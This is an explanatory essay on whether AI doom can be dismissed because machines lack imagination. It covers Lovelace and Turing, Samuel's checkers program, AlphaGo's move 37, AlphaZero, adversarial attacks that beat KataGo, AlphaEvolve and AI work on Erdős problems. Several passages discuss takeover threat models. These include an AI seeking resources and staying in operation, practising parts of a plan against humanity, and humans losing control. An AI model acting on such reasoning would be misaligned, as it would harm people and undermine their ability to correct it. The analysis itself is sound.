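# Can arguments for AI doom be dismissed because machines lack the imagination to plan destruction?

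## The argument from lack of imagination and its two versions

The argument from lack of imagination is an objection to the *doom argument*, which holds that advanced AI is likely enough to cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control, to warrant action. One of the plainest statements of this objection dates from February 2015, shortly after Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned of the danger from thinking machines. In *No, AI Won't Kill Us All*, Bertolucci (2015) asked Akli Adjaoute, the founder of a San Francisco company that sold AI software for spotting fraud, about this danger. Adjaoute answered that the fear was unfounded because computers, unlike people, have no imagination and so cannot wreak havoc.

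Adjaoute illustrated the argument with a bucket of water. If someone asks you to run with a full bucket from the tenth floor to the reception desk on the first, you object that you will get wet, because you picture the water spilling before you take a step. A computer, on his account, pictures nothing and only carries out instructions very fast. He took the same view of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He said that it did not know it was playing chess and that its play was "just another level of stupid calculation". Digital Journal's *Will artificial intelligence ever replace human cognition?* reports that in his later book, *Inside AI*, he still thinks it unlikely that machines will ever acquire imagination.

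### Whose imagination?

Adjaoute was talking about the imagination of machines. Other sceptics start from the imagination of people, and the two lines of thought need separate treatment because different evidence bears on them. The *machine version* runs:

1. An AI could destroy humanity only by devising a plan to do so.
2. Devising such a plan takes imagination.
3. Computers have no imagination and never will.
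4. Therefore AI cannot destroy humanity.

Anyone who grants the three premises must grant the conclusion. Without the words "and never will", though, the conclusion covers only today's machines, and the doom argument is mostly about machines nobody has built yet. The first premise is also weaker than it looks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI might lead to extinction. One is through accidents and misuse by malicious people, and the other is through systems that pursue goals of their own at odds with human interests. In a case of misuse, a person can supply the idea, and a machine with no imagination might still help carry it out.

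The *human version* of the argument is about *routes*, physically possible sequences of events by which AI could cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

1. People have tried to describe a convincing route.
2. They have failed.
3. If there were a route, they would probably have found one by now.
4. Therefore there is probably no route.

This is an argument from a failed search, so its conclusion is only probable. It doesn't depend on what goes on inside a computer, and it could be sound even if machines had plenty of imagination. An essay in the magazine Noema comes close to it when it calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely and dependent on dubious assumptions. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have restated the idea as a hypothesis and tried to refute it.

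In the definition of a route, *extinction* means that no human survives, so a disaster that killed nearly everyone would not count. *Loss of control* means that humans can no longer correct, stop or overrule AI systems, whether or not anyone has died. A sceptic could therefore show that killing the last survivor would be very hard without showing that humans would stay in control. Swoboda and colleagues point out that writers on both sides switch between "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk without saying which they mean.

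People often combine the two versions. They argue that AI learns what it knows from people, that people are poor at inventing ways to destroy life, and that a learner cannot surpass its teachers, so AI will be poor at it too. The first step appears in Mind Matters' *AI Large Language Models* (2025), a summary of a podcast in which Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, and Eric Holloway maintain that language models can only remix what people have made, and that any creativity in the result is human. The claim about learners and teachers is nearly the title of Mind Matters' *AI Ascends — But Not Above Its Teachers* (2025). The step to safety appears in the announcement of Al Jazeera's *Bottom Line* (2023), an interview with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, where the suggestion that AI is a "mashup" of online material appears alongside his conclusion that humanity has nothing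 to fear.

The joined argument depends on people being bad at inventing ways to destroy life, while the human version depends on their being good enough at it that a serious search would have found a way if one existed. These assumptions are in tension, because the worse people are at the task, the less their failure to find a way proves.

A sceptic can avoid outright contradiction by conceding that a route to destruction may exist that people cannot see, while claiming that machines will not see it either. This abandons the human version of the argument and leaves only the claim that a machine cannot surpass the people it learned from. Defenders of the doom argument reject that claim. Their main concern is *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, including strategy. Such a system would by definition find plans that people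 miss, but the definition does not show that a machine can reach that level, which is the point in dispute.

### What imagination would have to be

The bucket example covers only half of what the machine version requires. To bear on danger, imagination has to mean both producing options that were not supplied and working out their consequences before acting. The person with the bucket works out consequences, but nobody asked them for a better way to get water downstairs. A current chatbot will also predict that the runner gets wet, and a sceptic can reply that it is repeating what people have written about spilled water. The dispute is then about the other half of the definition, whether a machine can produce an option that people had not already given it.

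The philosopher Margaret Boden offers a finer vocabulary for this. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable, and she treats it as a matter of degree. She distinguishes three ways of doing it:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
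- Exploring means moving about within an established style of thought and finding possibilities that were there all along. Noughts and crosses has none left to find. Chess has an astronomical number.
- Transforming changes the rules of the style itself, so that people can have thoughts which the old rules made impossible.

Boden also distinguishes ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that no one has had before. If a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, the idea is creative even though Shakespeare had it first.

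Both distinctions matter to the dismissal. A dangerous plan need not be transforming, since combining known facts might be enough, and it need not be historically new if nobody has guarded against the old idea. The human version is harder to refute. Its premise is that people have found no convincing route to destruction, so a counterexample would have to be a route that nobody had convincingly described before. Showing that a language model has produced one is difficult, because an idea that looks original may already be in its training text.

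Much machine invention works by *generate-and-test*. A program produces many candidates, often by randomly changing earlier ones, and scores each against some criterion. It then keeps the best, varies them and repeats. Good solutions can build up this way even though no single step requires insight.

Boden mentions programs of this kind that evolve images, find leaks in oil pipelines and help biochemists design molecules. She writes that judging variants is harder than producing them. A person had to choose the best images at each round because nobody could state an aesthetic standard clearly enough for the program to apply it. In domains with clearer standards, the program could choose by itself. Game positions and formal proofs are the clearest examples of a *checkable problem*, one whose proposed solutions can be tested quickly and reliably. A plan to overpower humanity is much harder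 to check, since no one can try it a million times and keep the attempts that worked. Success at chess is therefore weaker evidence about such plans than it may appear.

Boden argued in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that AI can model all three kinds of creativity. In 2004 she had warned readers not to expect a computer that made subtle combinations any time soon, because it would need a store of knowledge as rich as a person's and equally subtle ways of linking and judging its contents. Language models now have something like that store, but it is less clear whether they can judge its contents as subtly as a person does.

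### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

The machine version is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. To guard against exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program, still claimed in 1960 that machines give back only what people put in. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to concern about AI, includes the objection "AI Can't Generate Novel Plans" and traces it to Lovelace's remark.

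Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave the classic reply. Turing (1950) granted that Lovelace had no evidence of originality in the machines she knew about, but argued that this did not show they lacked it. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including an original one if such a machine is possible. On this view, Lovelace described the limits of what people in 1843 knew how to program. Turing also answered the complaint that a machine never does anything really new by asking who can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching.

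Turing's best-known point is that machines often surprised him, mostly, he wrote, because he had not bothered to calculate what they would do. People wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact knows all its consequences at once, so they see no merit in working those consequences out. For example, someone can write every line of a program and have no idea what it will produce.

Turing also proposed building a simple "child" program and educating it. A learning machine still does what people order it to do, but the order is to improve at some task, and much of what the machine ends up doing comes from its training and experience. Lovelace's remark can therefore be literally true of a learning machine and still rule out very little of what it might do.

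Marks rejects the reply. In *Artificial Intelligence Is No More Creative Than a Pencil* (2022), he allows that computers surprise people, but attributes this to deliberate programming, mistakes, or a search through a great many possible solutions. He credits the results of such a search to the programmer who chose the set of solutions. His views are current, since an engineering society's lecture listing, IEEE SMC's *Robert Marks* (2026), still offers a talk based on his book about what artificial intelligence will never do. In Mind Matters' *Chicken Little AI Dystopians*, he argued that AI can only follow algorithms, that creativity is not algorithmic, and that talk of a superintelligence destroying humanity is therefore fantasy.

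The point about credit is not a reason to feel safe. If a search finds a strategy that the programmer had not foreseen and that nobody can counter, philosophers may credit the programmer with the creativity, but the strategy is just as effective. Boden observed that people who deny creativity to computers on the usual grounds, such as the programmer's role or the machine's lack of consciousness, grant for the sake of argument that a computer's performance might match a person's. Marks needs a claim about performance, namely that machines will never produce effective plans that people don't already have.

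Some of his and his colleagues' arguments are of that kind. In the podcast on language models, Holloway cites model collapse, the deterioration that occurs when models train on text from other models, as strong evidence that AI will never be truly creative. This argument is at least about output, and people can test it. But model collapse applies less obviously to generate-and-test, where a check throws out bad candidates before the next round begins.

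Adjaoute's confidence about the future has a different weakness, which Turing described sixty-five years earlier. People see thousands of machines in their lives, each built for one narrow purpose, and conclude that all machines must be narrow. Deep Blue could not have imagined the bucket, but we can infer very little from that about a system built on other principles.

A person can give up Lovelace's objection and still be sceptical of AI doom. In *Why artificial intelligence isn't a threat to humankind*, Prescott accepted that complex programs often behave in ways their makers did not intend, but he still saw no cause for panic. He argued that a hostile AI would have to outwit people together with all the AI that stayed loyal to them.

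### Imagination and motive

Whether an AI could devise a destructive plan is a separate question from whether it would have any reason to pursue one. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* addresses the second question. It argues that intelligence went along with a struggle for dominance among primates because natural selection gave them that drive, which intelligence alone does not produce. AI systems did not evolve, so they need not want to rule anyone. A common reply, which Swoboda and colleagues set out, is that an AI would not need a drive for dominance to seek resources and try to stay in operation, because both are useful for almost any goal. This dispute is serious, but its outcome would not affect the machine version of the argument, because how imaginative an AI is does not determine whether its goals are harmful.

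Adjaoute also argued that a program which analyses zeros and ones can never be aware of what it is doing. That too is a separate matter from whether it can plan, since Deep Blue presumably won at chess without being aware of it.

With motive and awareness set aside, the disagreement comes down to five questions.

1. Can machines originate strategy? If they can, the third premise of the machine version is false in the sense that matters for danger. The evidence comes from game programs and, more recently, from *agents*, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools, with little or no human direction between steps.
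2. Does the ability extend beyond checkable problems? A program that invents moves in Go gets a clear verdict at the end of every game, and a strategist in a human conflict rarely gets one in time.
3. Do unknown routes exist? Here the record of human foresight counts, above all the cases in which experts missed a destructive possibility or spotted it late.
4. Is planning the bottleneck? *Execution* is everything between having a plan and carrying it out: materials, skill, experiments, helpers, time and secrecy. If that is where destructive projects usually fail, a better imagination adds less danger than either side tends to assume.
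5. Does catastrophe require a destructive plan at all? If people could lose control step by step, without anyone or anything intending it, then the first premise of the machine version is false, and it no longer matters whether machines have imagination.

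## Checkers and Go: programs that played moves their makers had not thought of

In 1960 the journal *Science* carried a dispute about whether machines can originate anything. It was between the programmer who wrote a checkers program that learned from experience and Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who took such programs as a warning. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people often drew from it, that a man-made machine must always stay open to human correction. He argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits, and that this may make them both effective and dangerous.

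He argued in part that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, working it out may take them much longer than the machine takes to act, so their criticism may come too late. His evidence for originality came from checkers. He reported that after ten to twenty hours of play and training, a learning program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it. People who had played against such programs told him that the programs showed originality in their tactics and in the weight they gave to different parts of their strategy.

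The programmer, Arthur Samuel of IBM, replied that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine has no will and that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe in magic or to think that human will is an illusion.

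The remark about subsidiary intentions is a significant concession, because if a machine can derive new aims and methods from the ones it started with, the programmer may not know in advance what they will be. How much Samuel's program did this depends on how it worked.

### How Samuel's program learned

Checkers is too large to play by working out every possibility. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10^40 choices of move, which would take a machine 10^21 centuries at three choices every billionth of a second.

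His program therefore looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. In the opening it looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. It looked further when a capture was pending, up to a limit of twenty. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board, such as the difference in the number of pieces. It then chose a move using a procedure called *minimax*, working backwards from the scored positions to the current one and assuming that it would always pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the move with the lowest.

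Samuel added two kinds of learning. In *rote learning*, the program stored positions from its games along with the scores that looking ahead had given them. If a search three moves deep ended at a position whose stored score also came from a three-move search, the program could use that score and in effect see six moves ahead. Samuel found that the program also needed a way to favor quicker wins. With two kings against one, nearly every path eventually leads to a win, so the program could shuffle its pieces endlessly without lowering its score. He fixed this by slightly reducing a position's score for each move between it and the current position.

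In *generalization learning*, the program changed the weights in its scoring formula by playing against another version of itself. One version kept its weights fixed during each game. The other adjusted its weights after every move to bring its immediate score for a position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. If the adjusting version won, the fixed version copied its weights. If it lost, Samuel's procedure changed its weights at random and the two played again.

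Samuel supplied the rules, the search procedure and a list of features that he thought might matter, which he described as redundant and incomplete. In generalization learning, he did not supply the features' weights or even say whether each feature was good or bad. He also resisted the temptation to add standard openings and other human knowledge of how to play. He did specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if he had specified the opposite, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

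Samuel's reply to Wiener is therefore right about goals, since the program pursued the aim he had given it and would have pursued the opposite aim just as well. But the reply is wrong about strategy if it means that the programmer had already thought of the strategy the program ended up with. Samuel wrote in the summary of his 1959 paper that a computer can learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program, in eight or ten hours of machine time.

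In *God and Golem, Inc*, finished in 1963, Wiener argued that Samuel could not have foreseen all the program's new habits, because he should then have had no difficulty beating it, yet for a considerable period it beat him rather consistently. This doesn't quite follow, because a program could beat its author just by calculating further ahead, even if he had foreseen all its habits. The weights are better evidence, because they changed how the program judged positions and Samuel did not choose them.

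Wiener also reported that Samuel was not a checkers expert and began to win again after a little more instruction and practice. The program's later record was modest, and its famous 1962 win over Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the best players in the country, is weak evidence of original strategy. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* quotes Jonathan Schaeffer's history of that game. By Nealey's account, nearly all the play before his losing move had already been published. That move let the program get a king without giving anything up, and Schaeffer notes that the program later made a blunder that Nealey failed to punish. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program lost all eight of its games against the two contestants for the world championship.

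After the rematch, Nealey said that the program sometimes found extraordinary moves that an imaginative person might never find, and that its "complete lack of imagination is its most formidable strength". He agreed with the sceptics that machines lack imagination, but thought this made the program a more dangerous opponent. Someone who uses "imagination" in his sense can accept the third premise of the machine version, that machines lack it, but must then reject the second, that devising a plan requires it.

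Samuel did not change his mind about the danger. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an almost paranoid obsession with automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He also criticised Wiener's more complacent view in 1952 that computers would always be severely limited because they were so much less complex than the brain. Samuel said Wiener had wrongly assumed that what was difficult was impossible.

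### How AlphaGo chose move 37

The checkers program left room for doubt because it never reached the level of the best humans, but Go removed that doubt. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are often more than two hundred legal moves, and simply counting the stones doesn't show who is ahead. According to *Scientists in silico?* (2017), people had thought the game was essentially out of reach of computers for the foreseeable future.

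In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. At move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where a human professional would normally have played closer to the edge. One commentator thought it was a mistake, but the move was strong, and AlphaGo won the game. Metz (2016), in the Wired article *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future*, reported that AlphaGo had calculated the chance of a human playing it as about one in 10,000.

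*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the design that let the program play a move it rated very unlikely for a human, even though it had been trained on human games. The design has three main parts.

The *policy network* takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. The team trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players on an online server, until it predicted the human's move 57 percent of the time. They also made a stronger version that improved by playing against itself, but the version that imitated humans worked better for the search, probably because it gave weight to a wider range of promising moves. Because AlphaGo used the human-imitating version, it had an estimate of what a human would do.

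The *value network* takes a position and estimates who will win. The team trained it on positions from games the program had played against itself, each labeled with the result of its game. It therefore learned from outcomes, and human opinion about good moves affected it only indirectly.

The *tree search* combines the two. It repeats four steps many thousands of times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest scores, for both sides in turn, until the search reaches a position it has not yet explored.
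2. Add that position to the tree and ask the policy network for the probabilities of the moves available there.
3. Evaluate the position, using the value network together with a quick simulated game played to the end.
4. Pass the evaluation back up the path, updating the average value and the number of visits for every move along it.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has visited most. In the selection step, each move's score is

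value + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here *value* is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through the move, and *prior* is the policy network's probability for it. *Total visits* counts all visits to moves from the same position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The part after the plus sign is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited. It grows slowly as the search visits other moves from the position and shrinks each time the search visits this one.

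As a made-up example, suppose values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, c is 5, and the search has made 4,000,000 visits, whose square root is 2,000. The favoured move has a value of 0.5, a prior of 0.4 and nearly all the visits. Its bonus is 5 × 0.4 × 2,000 / 4,000,001, or about 0.001, so it scores about 0.501. Another move has a prior of 0.0001 and no visits. If its unknown value is counted as 0, it scores 5 × 0.0001 × 2,000 / 1 = 1.0, so the search tries it next.

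Whether the search keeps trying the move then depends on how it evaluates the positions that follow. The bonus falls to 0.5 after one visit, 0.33 after two, and so on. If those positions are worth 0.3, the move's score falls below 0.501 after four visits and the search returns to the favourite. If they are worth 0.55, the move beats the favourite even without a bonus, and the search keeps returning to it.

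A search that followed this rule from the beginning would have tried the rare move after about one million visits, when its bonus first overtook the favourite's score. If the move's evaluations stayed at 0.55, it would receive most of the remaining three million visits, and AlphaGo would play it. The search can therefore lead AlphaGo to choose a move that people rarely play. The policy network affects how soon the search tries a move, but whether the search keeps it depends on the evaluations.

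Nobody told AlphaGo that this move was good in this position, or supplied the continuations that made it good. A sceptic in Marks's position can object that AlphaGo still produced no option that people had not supplied, since the rules of Go already contain every legal move. That is true of single moves, but it is equally true of Lee Sedol's. In Boden's terms, AlphaGo explored the game without transforming it, and exploring was enough to beat Lee.

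The same formula may explain how AlphaGo could miss strong moves. Lee won the fourth game after a brilliant 78th move, and Metz reported that AlphaGo had rated this move, too, as a one-in-10,000 choice for a human. A position several moves deep in the tree gets far fewer visits than the current one. In a position with 10,000 visits, a reply with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, usually too small for the search to try it. A program that searches this way can find a very unusual move for itself but fail to prepare for an equally unusual reply.

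### Programs with no human teachers

AlphaGo first learned from human games, so it did not settle the claim that a learner cannot surpass its teachers. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules and a single untrained network that produced both move probabilities and an estimate of the chance of winning. Its play was nearly random at first.

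For each move, the program ran a search guided by its network. Because the search looked ahead, its choice was usually better than the network's first guess. The team then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved network then guided a better search, whose results trained the network again. *Scientists in silico?* reports that within three days the program could beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

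The team also trained a similar network on human professional games. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but the self-taught program soon became the stronger player. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and later favored variations that human players had not known.

People had still written the rules and the learning procedure, so Samuel could have repeated that nothing came out that had not been put in, even though the program's makers had given it no strategy. The program's play refutes the general claim that a machine cannot surpass the people it learned from, at least for Go. It is weaker evidence about language models, which do learn mainly from what people have written.

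DeepMind then extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in a program called AlphaZero. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program at the time, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm That Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*).

A program might win only because it calculates more deeply, so winning does not show that it has new ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaZero for ideas. They defined a concept as a direction in the space of numbers the network computes internally as it processes a position. To find these directions, they compared positions along the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions along lines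 its search had considered and found worse.

Many of the directions could have been meaningless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. To see whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether this student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions. They also tested whether the concept was new by checking whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could.

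Four leading grandmasters then took part in a three-stage experiment. They first chose moves in positions that illustrated the surviving concepts. Next they studied such positions along with AlphaZero's moves and continuations. Finally they chose moves in new positions. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often in the last stage than in the first.

Four players are a small sample, and some of the gain may have come from practice with this kind of problem. Even so, calculation alone probably does not explain AlphaZero's unusual moves, because the grandmasters improved after studying them and could not have copied its calculations. They seem to have learned something general enough to use in a new position. The study also supports part of Wiener's argument about speed. AlphaZero learned chess in hours in 2017, and several years passed before researchers could extract some of what it had learned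 and teach it to people.

### What a game provides

All of these successes depended on features that games have and most human conflicts lack. Samuel explained in 1959 that he chose checkers partly because a game removes many of the complications of a real-life problem. His requirements included a definite goal, an intermediate sign of progress towards it, and definite rules known in advance. He noted that many economically important problems do not meet the requirement about rules.

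AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and its method depended heavily on the conditions Go provides. The rules are exact, so a simulated game was as good as a real one, and losing did no harm. Each game also ended with a clear result, from which the program could learn which of its unusual ideas had worked. Without those results, the search could still have produced strange moves, but the program could not have distinguished move 37 from a blunder.

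Wiener similarly thought that learning machines could take over any function that has a clear, objective measure of success. Without one, he wrote, the task becomes like the croquet game in *Alice in Wonderland*, in which the balls walk off and the Queen keeps changing the rules. No player can learn a successful policy in such a game because winning has no meaning.

In his 1960 article, Wiener expected people to use learning machines to control nuclear weapons. He saw that the machines could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train the machines would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what a country actually wanted, he argued, the machine might win on points while sacrificing everything the country cared about, including its survival. Without a good simulator, a machine is less likely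 to find a successful strategy, but it can still endanger the people who rely on it.

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020) presented MuZero, a later program that planned without being given the rules. It built its own model of how each game developed, used that model to look ahead, and matched AlphaZero's strength in Go. But it still needed to learn from an enormous number of games, each of which produced a score. An AI could use this method to practise only the parts of a plan against humanity that it could test separately.

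In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) asks readers to imagine a trillion insights like move 37, across many domains. He also quotes Ke Jie, one of the greatest human Go players, who said after playing a later version of AlphaGo that no human had touched even the edge of the truth of Go. Ke Jie's remark is good evidence that strong strategies can remain undiscovered after thousands of years of human effort. Nielsen's thought experiment is not evidence that the ability to find such moves will spread from Go to domains without a clear test of success, and he does not offer it as proof.

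Chess has the same limit as an analogy for conflict with a superintelligence. A chess player cannot refuse to play, call for help or unplug the opponent.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Game-playing programs can also have weaknesses within the games they play. KataGo, an open-source Go program that uses methods based on AlphaZero's, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained other programs solely to beat it. Those programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo when it ran at settings strong enough for superhuman play.

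The adversaries were not good at Go. They trained by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo, and their search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. The most effective strategy was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring around a group of the adversary's stones while surrounding that ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack succeed less often but did not stop it.

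Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a bot running KataGo, without computer help during play. The attack also worked to some extent against other leading Go programs that the adversary had not trained against.

The attack had a precedent in checkers. In his draft *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), Samuel recalled that a later version of his program showed real promise at first. Then players below master level discovered its basic limitations and learned to steer it into positions that it played very badly. KataGo was far stronger, but its average strength still did not protect it from an opponent who knew its weaknesses.

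Later defences helped only in part. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three of them by training new adversaries against each:

| Defence | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on hand-made positions that showed the ring attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of attack and retraining | 81% |
| Replacing the network with one of a different design, a vision transformer | 78% |

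The defences stopped some known attacks, but none of the three withstood an adversary that could practise against the defended program, even though the rules of Go never change and the developers knew what kind of attack to expect. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

These results help the sceptic by undermining the step from "better than any human at strategy" to "humans cannot win". A system can be far stronger than people in ordinary play and still have a flaw that a much weaker opponent can exploit repeatedly. The results also give some support to Prescott's point that a hostile AI would have to face the AI systems loyal to people, since a weaker program found KataGo's flaw. But they don't support the claim that machines cannot originate strategy, because a program worked out the ring attack and people then learned it from the program.

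How reassuring this is depends on whether people would get the chance to practise. The adversaries needed a fixed copy of KataGo that they could lose to many times without harm. Developers who hold a copy of a dangerous system could attack it in the same way before releasing it, to look for flaws that would let them stop it. People who first met such a system in a real conflict would have had no practice, and they might not survive the first loss.

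## Mathematics and research ideas: how original language models are

AlphaGo Zero's success does not show that language models can go beyond the human writing they learn from. Mathematics is a good place to test whether they can. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and software can check one written in a suitable programming language. Mathematicians also keep lists of unsolved problems. A model that solves one of these has probably not copied the answer, although a well-publicised claim in 2025 that a model had solved such problems turned out to be wrong.

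### AlphaEvolve and its evaluator

In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a generate-and-test system in which language models write the candidates. Each candidate is a computer program that encodes a possible solution to a problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the loop works:

1. The user supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an *evaluator*, a procedure that gives every candidate a score.
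2. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and changes them.
3. The evaluator scores the new programs.
4. The system keeps the better ones, and the model changes those in turn.

One of its best-known results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Novikov and colleagues, who built the system, reported in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the method multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method applied twice. The saving matters because computers can split large matrices into blocks and apply the method repeatedly. The result is also easy to confirm by working through the algebra. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for research, lists other uses of AlphaEvolve in data-centre scheduling and hardware circuit design.

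Many older programs of this kind changed their candidates at random. A language model can draw on what it has learned about programming and mathematics, so more of its changes are worth testing. The search can still succeed when most of the changes are wrong, because the evaluator discards those.

Writing the evaluator can be hard, though. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and the kinds of scoring that led it to valid solutions. They had to work out exactly what would count as a solution without knowing one. AlphaEvolve therefore shows that a language model can help find something new when people can say precisely how to recognise it.

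### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, was famous for posing hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that catalogues them. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten of them that nobody had solved before.

The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom objected at once, explaining that he marked a problem as open when he did not personally know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. The researchers admitted the mistake, and most of the posts disappeared.

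The episode supports the sceptics' warning that an answer may look original only because the reader has not seen the source. It also showed that a model could find useful results that a specialist had overlooked, which does not require originality.

Seven months later, in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about the unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. This time Bloom was impressed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, he and Adamczewski describe this and two other AI solutions to famous Erdős problems as a watershed in AI's ability to do meaningful mathematical research.

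They also explain why such announcements are poor evidence of the models' general ability. Companies publish their successes but rarely say how many problems they tried, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped. Bloom and Tom Adamczewski, of the research organisation Epoch AI, therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included a conjecture only if a human solution would have deserved a paper in a high-level journal.

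Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Of the five models tested, only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any of the conjectures, and it solved two.

Epoch AI then gave the same model further attempts, often with larger budgets. These brought the total to five.

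| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. Epoch AI concluded in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that such breakthroughs were real but still fairly uncommon.

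Problem 1 provides an example of this kind of breakthrough. Erdős came to it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property. So does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős wanted to know how small the largest member could be in a set of a given size.

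For a set of *n* powers of two, starting from 1, the largest member is half of 2^*n*. Mathematicians had found large sets that brought the fraction down from a half to about 0.22, and Erdős conjectured that it could not go below some fixed positive number. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as close to zero as you like if the set is large enough. Its argument used linear algebra, a standard part of mathematics, and Bloom found it more natural to restate it using lattices, which are regular grids of points.

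The answer to problem 74 was also unexpected. Erdős and two colleagues had suspected that a certain kind of infinite network existed, but Astra proved that it does not. A model that only repeated expert opinion would have been wrong in both cases.

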